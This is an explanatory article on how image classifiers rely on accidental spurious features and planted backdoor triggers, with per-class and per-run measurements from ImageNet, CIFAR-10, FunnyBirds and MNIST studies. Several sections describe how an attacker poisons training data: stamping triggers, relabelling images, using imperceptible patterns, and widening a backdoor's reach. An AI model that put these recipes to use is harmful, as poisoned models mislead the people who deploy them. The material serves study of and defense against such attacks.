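# How Strongly Neural Networks Rely on Spurious or Poisoned Features, Across Classes and Across Training Runs

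## Spurious features, backdoors and how reliance is measured

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, into a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled, and it can come to depend on properties of those examples that have nothing to do with what the classes mean. Some of these properties are accidents of data collection; for example, most photographs of one animal might carry the watermark of one picture agency. Others are there because someone planted them. In both cases, the strength of the dependence varies between the classes of one network and between networks trained on the same data with the same procedure.

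A classifier has many adjustable values, called weights, which usually start out random. For each input it computes one score per class, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training takes small batches of labelled examples, measures the error between the network's probabilities and the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and a training run may take dozens or hundreds. This procedure includes no definition of a heron or a stop sign, so the network can learn any regularity that lowers the error on the training labels.

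### Core and spurious features

*Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of classifiers for the photograph collection ImageNet, defines core features as those that are always part of an object's definition. Spurious features tend to appear alongside the object without being part of it, as fingers do in photographs of the class "band aid". Many researchers say "shortcut" instead, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous. Its example is a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks rather like an elephant's. A network that relies on texture will label most photographs correctly but may well mislabel this cat.

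A spurious feature helps a network as much on test images from the same source as on the training set, because both contain the same accidental correlation. A good score on those images is therefore no evidence that the network has learned the core feature.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic backdoor attack that needs no access to the inside of the network. The attacker chooses a target class and a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of the picture. They add the trigger to some randomly chosen training images, change those images' labels to the target class, and return them to the training set. Whoever uses the data then trains a network in the ordinary way.

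The backdoor works because the stamped images' core features point to the source class but their labels don't, so only the trigger accounts for the label. Training strengthens the link from trigger to target class until it outweighs everything else in the image. The network still learns the normal task from the untouched images, so its accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes. Very little poison can be enough. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) stamped a patch on 150 of the 50,000 training images (0.3%) in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The trained network assigned practically every stamped test image to the target class, and its accuracy on clean images was 94.7%, the same as without poison.

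Training does not distinguish a backdoor trigger from an accidental spurious feature, because both are patterns that predict a label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that telling them apart is impossible in principle without strong assumptions about the data, and points out that a tennis ball acts as a naturally occurring trigger for ImageNet classifiers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found trigger-like patches in ordinary downloaded networks that nobody had poisoned.

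Spurious features and backdoors differ most obviously in intent. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that read program code, separates backdoors that an attacker implants from "natural" ones that a model learns from clean but biased data. Labels are a less reliable way to tell the two apart. The basic backdoor attack gives poisoned examples false labels, whereas a heron photograph with a watermark has a true one. But some attacks, including two that Tajalli and colleagues tested, poison only images that already belong to the target class and leave every label correct.

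The attacker's control over the trigger also varies. Someone who plants a pixel pattern can add it to any input they can access, but has to add it each time. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also describes triggers that are already in the scene, such as a car of a rare colour, which work on inputs the attacker never modifies. Planted triggers have a large advantage for measurement because the experimenter knows exactly what they are.

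### Reliance as an intervention

To measure how much a network relies on a feature, an experimenter has to add the feature to an input, keep everything else the same, and see how much the output changes. Counting how often the network predicts a label when the feature is present is not enough. A network may label nine in ten watermarked pictures "heron" simply because nine in ten of them show herons.

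Let p(k | x) be the probability that the network gives to class k for input x. The log-odds are L(k | x) = ln[ p(k | x) / (1 − p(k | x)) ], which is 0 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%. Write x + f for the same input with feature f added. The reliance of class k on feature f is then

R(k, f) = mean over x of [ L(k | x + f) − L(k | x) ].

The definition also works with probabilities instead of log-odds, and for removing a feature instead of adding one. "Everything else" stays the same only if the feature is something like a stamped patch. Fingers are harder to add without changing anything else, because pasting them into a photograph covers whatever was behind them.

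In a similar measure, Hermann and colleagues vary a core and a spurious feature separately over a grid of 900 artificial inputs and test which one the network's decisions follow more closely. They report means over ten training runs, which is reasonable for their question but hides the variation between runs.

A further problem with planted triggers is that they may affect even a network that was not trained on them, for instance by hiding part of the object. To account for this, *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), a study of large language models, tests a clean and a poisoned model, each on both plain and triggered inputs. It measures the margin M, the target class's logit minus the source class's. The effect of the trigger alone is M(clean, triggered) − M(clean, plain), and the effect of the altered weights alone is M(poisoned, plain) − M(clean, plain). Subtracting both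 from the total shift, M(poisoned, triggered) − M(clean, plain), leaves the interaction, the effect that appears only when a poisoned model receives the trigger.

### Attack success rate and its ceiling

Work on backdoors mostly reports a different number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of inputs from outside the target class that the network assigns to that class once the trigger is added. Gao and colleagues define it over clean test samples without excluding the target class. Under that definition, an accurate network with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 10% on ten equally common classes, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.

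ASR counts a success whenever the target class has the highest probability, regardless of the margin. Suppose a trigger raises the target probability on every test image from 1% to 60% in one network and from 1% to 99.99% in another. ASR is 100% in both, but the log-odds shift is 5.0 in the first and 13.8 in the second. ASR also excludes shifts that leave another class with the highest probability. If a trigger raises the target probability from 0.01% to 30% while the true class stays at 60%, ASR is zero even though the log-odds shift is 8.4.

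Real attacks do cluster at the maximum ASR. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for four quite different attacks, although the strongest response of a single internal channel to the trigger was about a hundred times larger in one of these networks than in another. For a related reason, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) replaced ASR in its detailed comparisons with a continuous score based on the similarity between the network's internal representations of two stamped images. The stated advantage was that this score tracks ASR with much lower variance.

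With log-odds, though, a few extreme inputs can dominate the mean. If the log-odds shift by 20 on one image in ten and stay the same on the other nine, R is 2.0 even though the trigger has changed at most one answer in ten. It is therefore worth averaging probabilities as well. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a blog post from a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses mean log-odds throughout and warns that averaging probabilities can give somewhat different results.

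### Three sources of variation

Measured reliance on a feature can vary between classes of the same network and between training runs. It can also vary between repeated measurements of the same class and network, because each measurement is a mean over a sample of test inputs, and another thousand inputs would give a slightly different mean.

Published error bars usually include only measurement error, not variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points for a 1,000-item test and variation between training runs roughly twice as large.

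The clearest separation of training-run variation from test-sampling error comes from speech recognition, where groups of speakers take the place of classes. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one speech model six times, changing only the seed. For Black speakers, the group with the most transcription errors, the error rate differed by 4.68 points between the best and worst runs. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which comes from resampling the test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. If anything, these widths understate the difference, because the range of six values covers only about two and a half standard deviations, while a 95% interval covers nearly four. Assuming roughly normal spreads, the standard deviation across runs was about four times the standard deviation from resampling.

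A bigger test set does not fix this variation between seeds either. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval around the ratio of worst to best group became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation over seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. Ordinary validation would also have missed the problem, because the six runs were within 0.04 points of each other on test recordings of the same kind as the training data.

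### What a seed controls

The seed initializes the random number generator used in training. In an image classifier, it typically determines the starting weights, the order of the examples, the random changes made to each picture (augmentation), and which units are randomly switched off during training (dropout). In a poisoning experiment, it may also determine which images get the trigger. If so, runs with different seeds train on different data, and the spread between them reflects both the choice of poisoned images and the randomness of training.

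The effects of random starting weights, data order and augmentation do not simply add up. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared 64-epoch runs in which everything random varied with runs in which only the starting weights varied. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.160% in the first case and 0.158% in the second, so fixing the data order and augmentation removed almost none of the spread. In shorter runs, slightly changing one starting weight was enough to make two networks disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions.

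The random seed does not control all the randomness in training. Graphics processors, the usual hardware for training, carry out some operations in a varying order to save time. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) explains that an experimenter can switch this variation off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but cannot control it with a seed. With all else fixed, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) obtained identical networks on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors the weights diverged within 100 training steps.

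"Six seeds" can therefore mean different things in different studies. Ginjala and colleagues started every run from the same trained weights, so the seed affected only data order and dropout. When they turned dropout off, the standard deviation across seeds on their main measure was 78% of its original value.

### An invented example: three classes, four runs

The figures in this example are invented. A classifier sorts photographs of herons, otters and foxes, and in the training data most pictures of each animal carry the watermark of a different agency. A researcher trains the network four times on the same pictures, with a different seed each time. For each class, the researcher adds that class's watermark to pictures without one and records the mean change in the class's log-odds. "Spread" is the standard deviation of this change across the four runs. For herons, the deviations from the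 mean are 2, −2, 1 and −1. Their squares sum to 10, so the spread is the square root of 10/3, or 1.83.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Class mean | Spread over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.83 |
| Otter | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.83 |
| Fox | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Run mean | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| Spread over classes | 2.65 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

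Retraining changes reliance on individual watermarks, but the run means barely change, staying between 2.9 and 3.1. Between run 1 and run 2, reliance on the heron watermark falls from 6.0 to 2.0, while reliance on the otter watermark rises from 1.0 to 5.0. The mean stays steady because these changes are in opposite directions. If the three classes had varied independently with the same spreads, the run means would have had a spread of about 0.86 instead of 0.08. Even 0.86 is less than half the spread for herons or otters alone.

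The class means are also misleading. Herons have the highest mean, at 4.0, but otters have a higher figure than herons in runs 2 and 4. Differences between class means account for 28% of the total variation in the twelve figures (the sum of squared distances from 3.0), and differences between run means account for 0.2%. The remaining variation, about 71%, is specific to particular combinations of class and run.

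With one figure per cell, that last share also includes measurement error. Measuring the same four networks again with fresh test pictures would give an estimate of that error. If a cell typically moves by 0.2 between measurements, the spread of 0.24 for foxes could be entirely measurement error, but the 1.83 for herons and otters could not.

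## Spurious features in ImageNet, class by class

The best-known per-class measurements of accidental spurious features date from 2021 to 2023 and use ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and roughly 1,300 training photographs for each. Because nobody planted these features, researchers first have to find out which ones the network has picked up.

### Finding the features

*Salient ImageNet* looks for them in the last layer before the class scores. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, this layer has 2,048 units, which the study calls neural features. Each class has its own weight for each unit, and a class's logit is the sum of all activations times these weights, plus a constant. The importance of feature j for class k is its average contribution to that sum:

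I(k, j) = w(k, j) × mean activation of j over the images that the network assigns to k.

The study kept the five most important features for each class. It used an adversarially trained network, one trained on pictures slightly altered to cause errors, because units in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.

Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then judged each pair of class and feature. They saw the five pictures that activated the feature most, heatmaps of the regions that activated it, and versions of the pictures that exaggerated whatever the feature responds to. A feature counted as spurious for a class if at least three workers said it focused on the background or on a separate object. The study covered 1,160 pairs, with five features for each of 232 classes drawn from those on which several networks did best or worst. Workers judged 160 pairs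 spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, all five features were spurious.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. They also found that the same feature can be spurious for some classes and core for others. For example, a unit that responds to mountains is spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski, but core for mountains, valley and volcano. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, report that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class. Calling a feature spurious therefore makes little sense without naming the class.

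The labels are not always clear-cut. For one Alpine ibex feature, three workers said the focus was on the background or a separate object and two said it was on the animal, so one vote decided the label.

### Noise on core and spurious regions

*Salient ImageNet* measured reliance on a feature as the drop in accuracy after adding random noise to the region that the heatmap marks. It used the 65 training images of a class that activated the feature most. The altered image is x + σ·m·z, where x is the original image, m is the heatmap (from 0 to 1) and z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The main tests used σ = 0.25, which leaves the picture's content recognisable.

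Adding noise to the fingers lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "band aid" by 41.5 points, and adding noise to the neighbouring keys lowered its accuracy on "space bar" by 46.2. Noise on the flowers around butterflies reduced accuracy by 21.5 points. With 65 images, the sampling error of such a drop is five or six points, so the difference between band aids and butterflies is probably real.

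The class "drake" is a more extreme case. The network recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise on core regions such as the head lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, but noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered it by at least 41.5. Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, 34 had one whose corruption lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than corrupting some core feature did. This criterion is lenient, since a class meets it if its most important spurious feature exceeds its least important core feature by that margin.

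Averages hide how much the classes differ. Across all classes, four standard networks lost on average about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones. But while "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" both start at 100% accuracy, much stronger noise (σ = 2) on their spurious regions reduces accuracy to about 40% for the arches and almost zero for the ostriches.

Moayeri and colleagues, including both researchers from the original study, later listed several problems with the noise measure. Noisy patches make an image unlike those the network normally receives, and the result depends heavily on the strength of the noise. Some networks are also trained with noise, so a smaller drop does not necessarily mean less reliance. This last problem is serious when comparing networks but matters much less when comparing classes within one network.

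### Features that are enough on their own

A drop under noise shows that a network uses the fingers when the band aid is also in the picture, but not what it does with fingers alone. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to the earlier method in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class when no object of that class is present. The objection is fair, but the two tests measure different things, and a feature could matter a great deal in one and hardly at all in the other.

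Their search used combinations of units instead of single ones. For each class, they computed the principal components of the weighted activations of all its training images, which are the directions in which these activations vary most. The class's logit is then exactly the sum of a constant and one contribution per component. One hummingbird component responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images. The earlier method had missed this feature. Two people checked the candidates, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

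The team chose 100 of these features, one per class, and for each collected 75 photographs that show the feature without the object, such as flags without a flagpole or graffiti without a freight car. They called this test set Spurious ImageNet. For each class, they compared the probability a network gives the class on these 75 photographs with the probability it gives on ImageNet's own test pictures of the class. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a random picture with the object gets a higher probability than a random picture without it. A network that ignores the feature should score 1. A score of 0.5 means the probabilities do not separate the two sets, and below 0.5 the pictures without the object usually get the higher probability.

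An ordinary ResNet-50 scores an average of 0.851 over the 100 classes. About sixty networks with the usual 1,000 classes, not counting adversarially trained ones, have averages between 0.748 and 0.924.

Single classes differ far more than the sixty averages, whose best and worst are only 0.18 apart. Neuhaus and colleagues show the hundred class values in charts and do not summarize their spread in one number, but they mention some extremes. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a mean AUC of 0.630 but scores 0.332 on bookshop, 0.279 on flagpole and 0.246 on Band Aid. The 0.246 means that in about three out of four pairs, the picture without a band aid got the higher band aid probability. The sampling error of an AUC from this many pictures is about 0.05, much too small to explain such low values. A far better network, a vision transformer with a mean of 0.917, still falls to about 0.5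 on its hardest classes, roughly 0.4 below its mean.

The same team also intervened inside the network, removing the spurious components' positive contribution to the class's logit without changing the images. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, this raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, but the gains varied widely by class. Bookshop gained 0.60 and flagpole 0.54, while 51 of the 100 classes gained less than 0.1, if anything.

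AUC also has a weakness, because it depends only on how the pictures rank by probability. For "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, one strong network has an AUC of 0.93 but still labels more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill". For "puck", the AUC is 0.69, and the network labels all 75 pictures of ice hockey "puck".

The set includes only photographs that at least two of four networks assigned to the class, so the scores exaggerate how often these features mislead a network in ordinary use. As a check, the team gathered ten pictures each of bird feeders, canals with buildings, and US flags without this filter. The adversarially trained network still labelled six of the bird feeder pictures hummingbird, eight of the canal pictures gondola, and seven of the flag pictures flagpole.

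### The watermark on the green apples

Watermarks allow a cleaner test than bird feeders because they are much easier to add to a photograph. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) altered pictures slightly so that a network would assign them to a chosen class. When the class was "granny smith", a green apple, something like text kept appearing. This happened because 90 of the 1,300 granny smith pictures in the training data carry a watermark, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. No other class seemed to have such a concentration of one watermark.

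The team then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures. In the table, precision is the share of "granny smith" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of granny smith pictures that the network labels correctly.

| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, granny smith | Recall, granny smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
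| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, with extra training data | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The large fall in precision comes from only a few pictures, because the granny smith class is so small. The percentages fit a test set with 30 granny smiths, which would mean that the ordinary ResNet-50 gave the label "granny smith" to 3 other pictures before the watermark and 22 afterwards. If the other 999 classes also had about 30 pictures each, the watermark's attack success rate is below 0.1%. The network lost about 4,000 correct answers overall, nearly all of them to classes other than granny smith. Boreiko and colleagues attribute this to lines in the watermark that resemble those of bows, safety pins and reels. The watermark does push the network towards granny smith, but rarely far enough to change its answer to that class.

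When the same method was used to alter a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but altering it towards "white shark" produced a grid of bars. Many white shark training photographs show parts of the cage that protects the diver.

### Ranking pictures by their spurious cues

Moayeri and colleagues found a way to compare pictures with and without a cue that needs no new photographs. They score each picture of a class by how strongly it activates the class's spurious features:

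spuriosity(x) = mean over spurious features i of [ a(i, x) − mean(i) ] / sd(i),

where a(i, x) is the activation of feature i on picture x, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the class. Otters in water rank high and otters on land rank low. The "spurious gap" is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked test pictures of a class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest. The team computed it for 89 networks on the 357 classes with a known spurious feature. Averaged over classes, every network did worse without the cue, by 10 to 30 points.

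In 15.7% of the classes, however, the gap is negative. For "car wheel", accuracy is on average 54.2 points lower on the pictures that show the most of the car, because car bodywork is a core feature of ImageNet's car classes and the networks often choose one of those instead. A negative gap therefore doesn't show that a network ignores the feature, since the feature may count more strongly for another class. The gap is also not a pure measure of reliance, because the pictures at the two ends of the ranking differ in other ways. For example, some of the high-ranked ones contain two objects or have the wrong label.

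### Training data or training method?

Moayeri and colleagues conclude from these gaps that reliance depends far more on a network's training data than on how it is trained. The variance of the gap is 3.1 times larger across classes than across networks, and the class-by-class gaps of pairs of networks have an average correlation of 0.69.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The team calculated it by averaging each class over all networks and each network over all classes. Opposite changes cancel in the second average, as they did in the invented example of herons, otters and foxes, where the same calculation gives a ratio of 150.

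The correlation doesn't have this flaw, but a correlation of 0.69 means that one network's gaps account for only about 48% of the variance in another's. Some of the agreement may also come from the pictures, since all 89 networks were tested on the same ten at each end of the ranking. If a few of the low-ranked otter pictures are blurred, every network will show a gap for otters, whether or not it relies on water. The team reports stable results with different numbers of pictures, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

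Their attempt to reduce the gap is better evidence for the role of data, because it changed the data and kept all but the last layer of each network fixed. They retrained that layer in five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures of each class. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random pictures per class had no comparable effect.

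Results on Spurious ImageNet suggest that both data and method affect how strongly networks rely on spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues tested two versions of one vision transformer design. The one trained only on ordinary ImageNet scored 0.850, while the one first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k scored 0.917. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing them from flagpoles and hummingbirds.

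The differences can be even larger between networks trained on the same data, ordinary ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.851 and the adversarially trained one 0.630. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team used the adversarially trained network to find the pictures, and that network is also much less accurate in general. But another group's adversarially trained ResNet-50, which played no part in the search, scores only 0.651. ResNet-101, which is deeper than ResNet-50 and slightly more accurate, scores 0.748, 0.10 below the ordinary ResNet-50.

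Singla and colleagues also tested 42 ready-made networks with noise and found that sensitivity to spurious features depended heavily on how a network was built and trained. Vision transformers were more sensitive than convolutional networks such as ResNet, and adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive. They rated CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, as highly susceptible when it classifies pictures without further training. In the spuriosity rankings, however, the same kind of model did unusually well on pictures without the spurious cue. The two studies come from overlapping teams and use the same features, so their results probably conflict because they measure sensitivity differently. The rankings are more trustworthy here because networks differ so much in how they cope with noise.

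More recent evidence again suggests that method has an effect. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches (196 in this case) and can process it with one missing. They removed each patch in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. They then divided the average effect of the patches outside a box around the object by the average effect of those inside, so a ratio above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more. A second ratio uses the largest effect outside and inside the box, which can reveal a small watermark whose effect would disappear in an average over a hundred background patches.

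Kang and colleagues found that the training method substantially affected how much networks with the same architecture relied on the surroundings. In some classes, several networks relied strongly on the surroundings for many pictures, which suggests a common cause in the data. Their method avoids artificial noise, but a box is a crude boundary between core and spurious features. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that appears in two places, because the other copy remains in the picture.

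The three large comparisons, of 42, 89 and about sixty networks, used networks that were already trained, and none included the same network retrained with a new seed. Differences between these networks therefore combine the effects of architecture, training method and chance in a single run. They still set a rough upper limit on the chance effects, because two runs of the same procedure should on average agree at least as well as two runs of different procedures. But with a correlation of 0.69 between different networks, individual classes could still change a lot from one run to the next.

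## Planted triggers: which classes they affect

The ImageNet studies compare classes that have different spurious features, so a large gap in reliance between two classes may come from the features rather than the classes themselves. The studies don't show how much a network would rely on fingers if fingers appeared with ostriches instead of band aids. With a planted trigger, the experimenter can use the same pattern for every class tested, and can choose which classes' images contain it and how those images are labeled.

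### One patch with true and false labels

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, planted the same grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels in two copies of CIFAR-10. In one copy, they stamped it on 25% of the airplane pictures and left the labels unchanged. In the other, they stamped it on 10% of all pictures and changed the label of every stamped picture to "airplane". They then trained a simple convolutional network on each copy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

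In both copies, every picture with the patch is labeled "airplane". The copy with changed labels sets up the basic backdoor attack, in which the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture. In the copy with unchanged labels, every patched picture shows an airplane, so a network can classify it correctly without using the patch.

A network can learn a patch that it doesn't need for telling the classes apart. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a very simple kind of classifier, on points in a plane. When two classes differ only in height, training produces a horizontal boundary between them. If some points of one class also lie further to the right, the boundary tilts, even though a horizontal one would still separate the classes perfectly. The training error of such a classifier keeps shrinking as its confidence grows but never quite reaches zero, so an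 extra cue always helps a little.

To find out how the two networks represented patched pictures, the team used spectral signatures, an existing test for finding poisoned training data. The test takes all training pictures with a given label and records the network's internal activations a(x) for each. It then finds the direction v in which these activations vary most, and gives every picture an outlier score:

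τ(x) = [ (a(x) − ā) · v ]²,

where ā is the mean activation over all pictures with that label. The pictures with the highest scores are the suspects, and a defender would remove them and retrain.

When the labels were changed, every patched picture scored higher than every unpatched one (an AUC of 1.0), but the scores were barely better than chance at identifying patched pictures when the labels were left unchanged (an AUC just above 0.5).

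This is because the test detects pictures that do not fit their label. A frog labelled "airplane" still has many of a frog's features, and the network has to treat it as a special case, but an airplane with the patch still matches its label. An AUC of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the patch, because the outlier score measures how unusual a picture is among others with the same label, not how much the patch changes the output.

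The comparison is also complicated by a difference in the number of patched pictures. If both copies used the full training set, the copy with unchanged labels contained about 1,250 patched pictures and the copy with changed labels about 5,000. Patched pictures made up about a quarter of the pictures labelled "airplane" in the first copy and roughly half in the second. Both networks also had low validation accuracy, at 49.1% (unchanged labels) and 46.6% (changed labels), about half that of the CIFAR-10 networks that Tajalli and colleagues poisoned.

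### A backdoor and a shortcut in artificial birds

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison that comes closer to measuring reliance. It uses FunnyBirds, a program that builds artificial birds from parts such as beaks and eyes and places them in 3D scenes.

For the backdoor, the team created two classes of bird, put a green box into 33% of the training pictures of class 0, and changed the labels of those pictures to class 1. For the shortcut, they created ten classes and kept all labels correct. Half of the class 0 pictures contained between one and ten special background objects, which never appeared with the other classes. To encourage the model to rely on these objects, the team made the birds in classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks. They also kept the total number of background objects similar across classes, so that the number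 alone would not reveal the class.

The table shows results for three network designs. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the attribution by distributing the network's output score backwards through the layers until each pixel has a share. Each figure is the percentage of total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on the planted objects.

| Network | Backdoor: class 0 birds with box, labelled class 1 | Backdoor: attribution to box | Shortcut: class 0 birds with objects, labelled class 0 | Shortcut: attribution to objects |
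|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.9% | 28.6% | 100.0% | 5.2% |
| VGG16 | 72.7% | 22.7% | 97.0% | 5.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 93.9% | 37.0% | 97.0% | 4.0% |

The high percentages for the shortcut don't measure reliance on it, because the bird and the objects both indicate class 0. Putting the objects behind birds of other classes would have been a better test. The attribution figures are more informative. The green box receives four to nine times the share of attribution that the shortcut objects do, which is consistent with the idea that a trigger matters more when the rest of the picture indicates a different class.

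Still, the two set-ups differ in more than their labels. One has two classes and a single box, while the other has ten classes and up to ten objects, which may cover a different share of the picture. The differences between the three network designs are also uncertain. The backdoor percentages are consistent with a test set of 33 pictures containing the box, so the gap between ResNet-18 and VGG16 would come from five pictures. Another training run might well reverse it.

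The networks' representations of the box and of class 1 overlapped. Bareeva and colleagues looked for the direction in which the activations of a late layer shift when the box appears. In ResNet-18, class 1 birds without a box also had high values in this direction. When the team suppressed it, the network labelled every class 0 bird with a box correctly, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1% because it now mistook many class 1 birds for class 0. In VGG16, suppressing the direction strengthened the backdoor, and the network now labelled every picture with the box as class 1. Networks with different designs can therefore represent the same trigger quite differently, even when they learn it from the same data.

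### Triggers that spread to other source classes

The green box had only one source class. In a network with ten classes, a trigger that an attacker plants in pictures of one class may also work on pictures of others. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, call this "collateral damage".

They took 1,000 automobile pictures from CIFAR-10, added a faint pattern, labelled them "truck" and put them in the training set with the 50,000 original pictures. One pattern changed four randomly chosen pixels. The other brightened every second pixel, like a chessboard, by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. They trained 25 networks for each pattern, choosing new automobile pictures each time. On test pictures of automobiles, the mean ASR was 97.8 ± 3.5% for the four pixels and 97.4 ± 1.4%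 for the chessboard.

For each network, they then added the same pattern to 1,000 test pictures from each of the eight classes that were neither automobile nor truck. This gave 200 rates for each pattern. Many of the networks classified a large share of the pictures in some of these classes as trucks, although the attacker had never poisoned those classes.

The team shows these rates in histograms and gives no average, but errors by their backdoor detector indicate how high the rates can get. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the detector searches for the smallest change that can be added to pictures of one class to move at least 80% of them to the other. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. In two of the 25 chessboard networks, the detector correctly identified "truck" as the target but named the wrong source class. Whenever it made this mistake, with either pattern,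 the attacker's own trigger moved more than 88.4% of pictures in the wrongly named class to "truck", so the backdoor worked nearly as well on these classes as on automobiles.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the spread to similarity between classes. If another class shares features with automobiles, a rule that classifies automobiles with the pattern as trucks will also apply to some of that class's images. This is plausible, but they do not break the rates down by class. Their histograms pool eight classes and 25 networks, so we cannot tell whether the same classes were affected in every network. The four-pixel pattern also varied between networks, which could produce differences in the rates.

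The training data may matter as much as similarity. The poisoned set contained no patterned ships labeled "ship", so nothing in the data limited the trigger to automobiles. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a backdoor more precise by adding correctly labeled, patterned pictures of all the other classes. They also trained 25 networks with the chessboard on all nine possible source classes, using only 100 pictures from each. The ASR across all nine was 99.0 ± 0.5%, so a broad backdoor required no more poisoned pictures than a narrow one.

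A weak trigger can be much less predictable. When Xiang and colleagues varied the strength of the four-pixel pattern, its success rate fluctuated widely at low strengths and stabilized only at higher ones. They suspect that some randomly chosen pixels were harder to learn because their surroundings were noisy. But they trained only one network at each strength, so randomness in training could explain the fluctuations equally well.

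### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Xiang and colleagues left all 5,000 original automobile pictures in the training set, without the pattern and with their true label. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, although one might expect them to weaken it or have no effect.

Their simplest experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner. They first trained a small network on 30,000 correctly labelled digits, to about 97% accuracy. They then continued training on 500 poisoned digits from 0 to 4, all with the trigger and the label 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the trigger. Half of the unpoisoned digits had an identical square in the bottom left corner, so that the network would not learn to associate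 any square with the label 7.

In some settings, the team also added digits from 0 to 4 without the trigger and with their true labels. They repeated the main settings 20 times, training a new initial network for each run. The percentages below are means over these runs.

When trained without clean digits, the network labelled almost every 0 to 4 that had the trigger as "7". Its attack success rate (ASR), the usual measure of a backdoor, was therefore close to perfect. But the network also labelled 83.5% of 0s to 4s without the trigger as "7", so adding the trigger could raise the rate by at most 16.5 percentage points. Adding clean digits to the training data removed this error but hardly changed the ASR, even though the "7" labels now depended on the trigger and mostly had not before.

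The effect was even larger on digits that had not been poisoned. Without clean digits, the network classified only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the trigger as 7s. With 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%. The network classified at most 0.3% of test digits without the trigger as 7s.

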